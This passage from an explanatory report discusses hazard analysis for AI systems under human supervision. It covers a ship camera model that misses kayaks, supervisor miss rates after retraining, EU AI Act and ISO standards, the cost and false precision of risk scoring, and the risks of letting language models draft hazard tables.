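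The third row is worth keeping even though the forward cameras are now always on, because a change in how the model responds to kayaks may mean that its responses to other things have changed too.

Bye suggests that an advisory system could deliberately mix bad advice with good so that operators have to keep thinking, though the paper calls this a wild idea. Planting errors in training sessions has some of the same benefit, without the danger that an operator acts on bad advice in a working plant.

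Article 9 of the AI Act requires evaluating risks that emerge from monitoring data after a system is on the market (Springlex, *Article 9 Risk management system*). ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, likewise requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after production. Neither specifies how much change should reopen an analysis.

### 8. Repeat the analysis after retraining or a change of display

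The supervisors' miss rate of 12 percent applies only to one model on one display. If a retrained model picks out kayaks more often, supervisors might stop checking the forward cameras and miss more of the kayaks it still fails to pick out. Moving those camera feeds to the edge of the screen could have a similar effect, even with the same model.

After each retraining, the company can replay stored recordings through the new model overnight and compare the feeds it chooses with those the old model chose. If they differ little, a small set of trials with supervisors may be enough to confirm that the old miss rate still holds. If they differ a lot, or the display has changed, the team should return to the guide words and repeat the full set of trials.

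EU law gives some companies a reason to avoid changing their systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system whose first unit is on the market before the new rules apply can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design remains unchanged. If the design changes significantly, the full requirements apply. The relevant recital leaves unclear whether retraining on new data is a significant change. A manufacturer might therefore keep an outdated model or a poor display longer than is safe.

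### Which laws and standards apply, and from when

Articles 9 and 14 do not yet apply to any high-risk system. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason was that technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published by then.

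Even in 2028, the two articles won't apply directly to most of the systems in the earlier cases. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment have their own safety laws, and the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment gave machinery similar treatment, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028. Software that reads mammograms is a medical device, so the articles will apply to it directly, although the Commission may limit requirements that duplicate existing device law.

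The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the ways an AI system becomes high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the recitals, this excludes AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience. The company that sells the ships' camera model could describe it as a convenience for busy supervisors. The definition still covers components whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, but the model is working as built when it leaves out a kayak. The definition doesn't make clear whether this kind of performance insufficiency counts as a malfunction.

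For remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Adding a second person does not always make the check more reliable. Stein cites experiments in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had not flagged. Separate verification may therefore matter more than the number of people.

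International standards go into more technical detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. It divides an AI component's life into creating, validating and running the model, and gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria, but doesn't prescribe a single procedure. Nemko Digital, a certification business, points out that companies can't be certified under it because it is a technical report.

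Its planned successor, TS 22440, is to turn the guidance into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes the same three uses of AI in its notice for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, and states that engineers should apply the document together with existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

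ISO 14971 and ISO 21448 are older and each cover one industry. ISO 21448 (2022), the car industry's standard on performance insufficiencies, comes closest to the third step of this procedure, because developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger these insufficiencies and for foreseeable misuse by drivers. Under both standards, the manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not more autonomous systems.

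### Cost, false precision and paper compliance

The procedure is expensive. If each simulator trial takes 15 minutes, 300 trials take 75 hours for every version of the display, and the simulator itself also costs money. Letting only one ship into harbour at a time adds a daily cost, because other ships have to wait.

As Mascherona and colleagues explain, UK law requires companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ship company could argue that the wait is too expensive, but it would then have to find a cheaper way of meeting its target, such as a lower speed limit near the kayaks. Stein would similarly reserve independent checks by people who haven't seen the AI's answer for the findings that matter most for safety. A company can also save work by adding the AI to analyses it already does. Ringstad and colleagues recommend this for oil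 and gas companies, which already review their safety barriers at each installation.

The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Chambers' proposal includes a table that ranks failures by the product of their scores, as the FMEA of the car's brakes did. A sensor attack that hides a real obstacle has a severity of 10, the highest in the table, but its product of 160 is the lowest. Erratic or roundabout routes have a severity of 7 and a product of 168. An engineer who worked down the list would address these routes before the attack.

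The ship calculation has similar problems. Its least certain number is the rate of 1 in 1,000 at which a ship fails to avoid a kayak by itself. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, the company would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure, and it expects five a year. It therefore can't treat "one collision in 1,400 years" as a forecast. The comparison between the designs is more reliable, because the doubtful rate affects all three almost equally. If the true rate were ten times as high, the last design would still carry less than a third of the original risk, but none of the three would meet the target. A log entry should give the range of results for plausible values of its least certain number, so that nobody assumes the target is safely met.

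Paper compliance means having every required document without making the system any safer. Ringstad and colleagues find current approaches to AI risk either too simple, because they only test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, or so detailed that companies would struggle to follow them, such as one American framework with hundreds of entries. They also criticise treating the operator as the ultimate barrier, which assumes that human oversight is possible. Chambers' factory worksheet does this in three of its five rows, where the existing safeguards include a person who can intervene. Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal still lacks practical tools.

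Each entry should have at least one requirement that the system could visibly fail, such as "supervisors miss no more than 18 percent of planted kayaks", and a named person who has to act when the system fails it. Such a requirement is much harder to satisfy with documentation alone than Article 14's wording on automation bias, which a company could satisfy with one slide in a training course. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer automation bias errors, while having to follow a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

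### Analysts who use language models

Engineers increasingly ask language models to draft fault trees and HAZOP tables, which would reduce the work in several of these steps. Bye tried something similar with the Halden paper, giving Microsoft's Copilot the abstract and asking it to write the rest. The draft concluded that AI redefines operational boundaries. On reflection, Bye disagreed, discarded the draft and argued instead that people must define the boundaries first.

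Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the main danger of an AI-written hazard analysis is what it discourages the reviewer from considering. A reviewer who starts with a plausible table spends most of the time checking its rows and little time looking for missing ones. Radiologists who rely on AI to direct their attention can miss tumours in the same way.

Siddique models it in the same way. If the language model finds a share q of the hazards, and the reviewer finds a share r of the ones it missed, the total is

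q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose the model finds 65 percent of hazards and an engineer working alone would find 85 percent. Siddique assumes that an engineer who reads the model's draft first, and has less time for the job, finds only about 9 percent of the hazards the model missed. Together they then find 68 percent, fewer than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer works first and the model then suggests additions, the total is 90 percent.

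The direction is plausible, but the numbers rest on Siddique's illustrative assumptions, not measurements. A third arrangement, in which three engineers and the model work separately, finds only 88 percent of hazards. It does worse than one engineer with a model because only its formula includes hazards that everyone overlooks. Adding those hazards to the formula for one engineer with a model could reverse the order.

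There is better evidence that the drafts need checking. In earlier studies that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA, and only 19 to 37 percent of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer such mistakes. But reviewers have less reason to look for omissions in a better draft, and Stein expects a reliable tool's most serious failures to come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

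The draft of TS 22440 includes an annex on AI tools. According to Siddique, it treats their output as correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors, so it does not cover a table whose rows are all correct but that omits kayaks. It is safer for the ship team to write its own table first, save a copy, and then ask a language model what is missing. The saved copy would also let an outside assessor see which hazards the team found without help.
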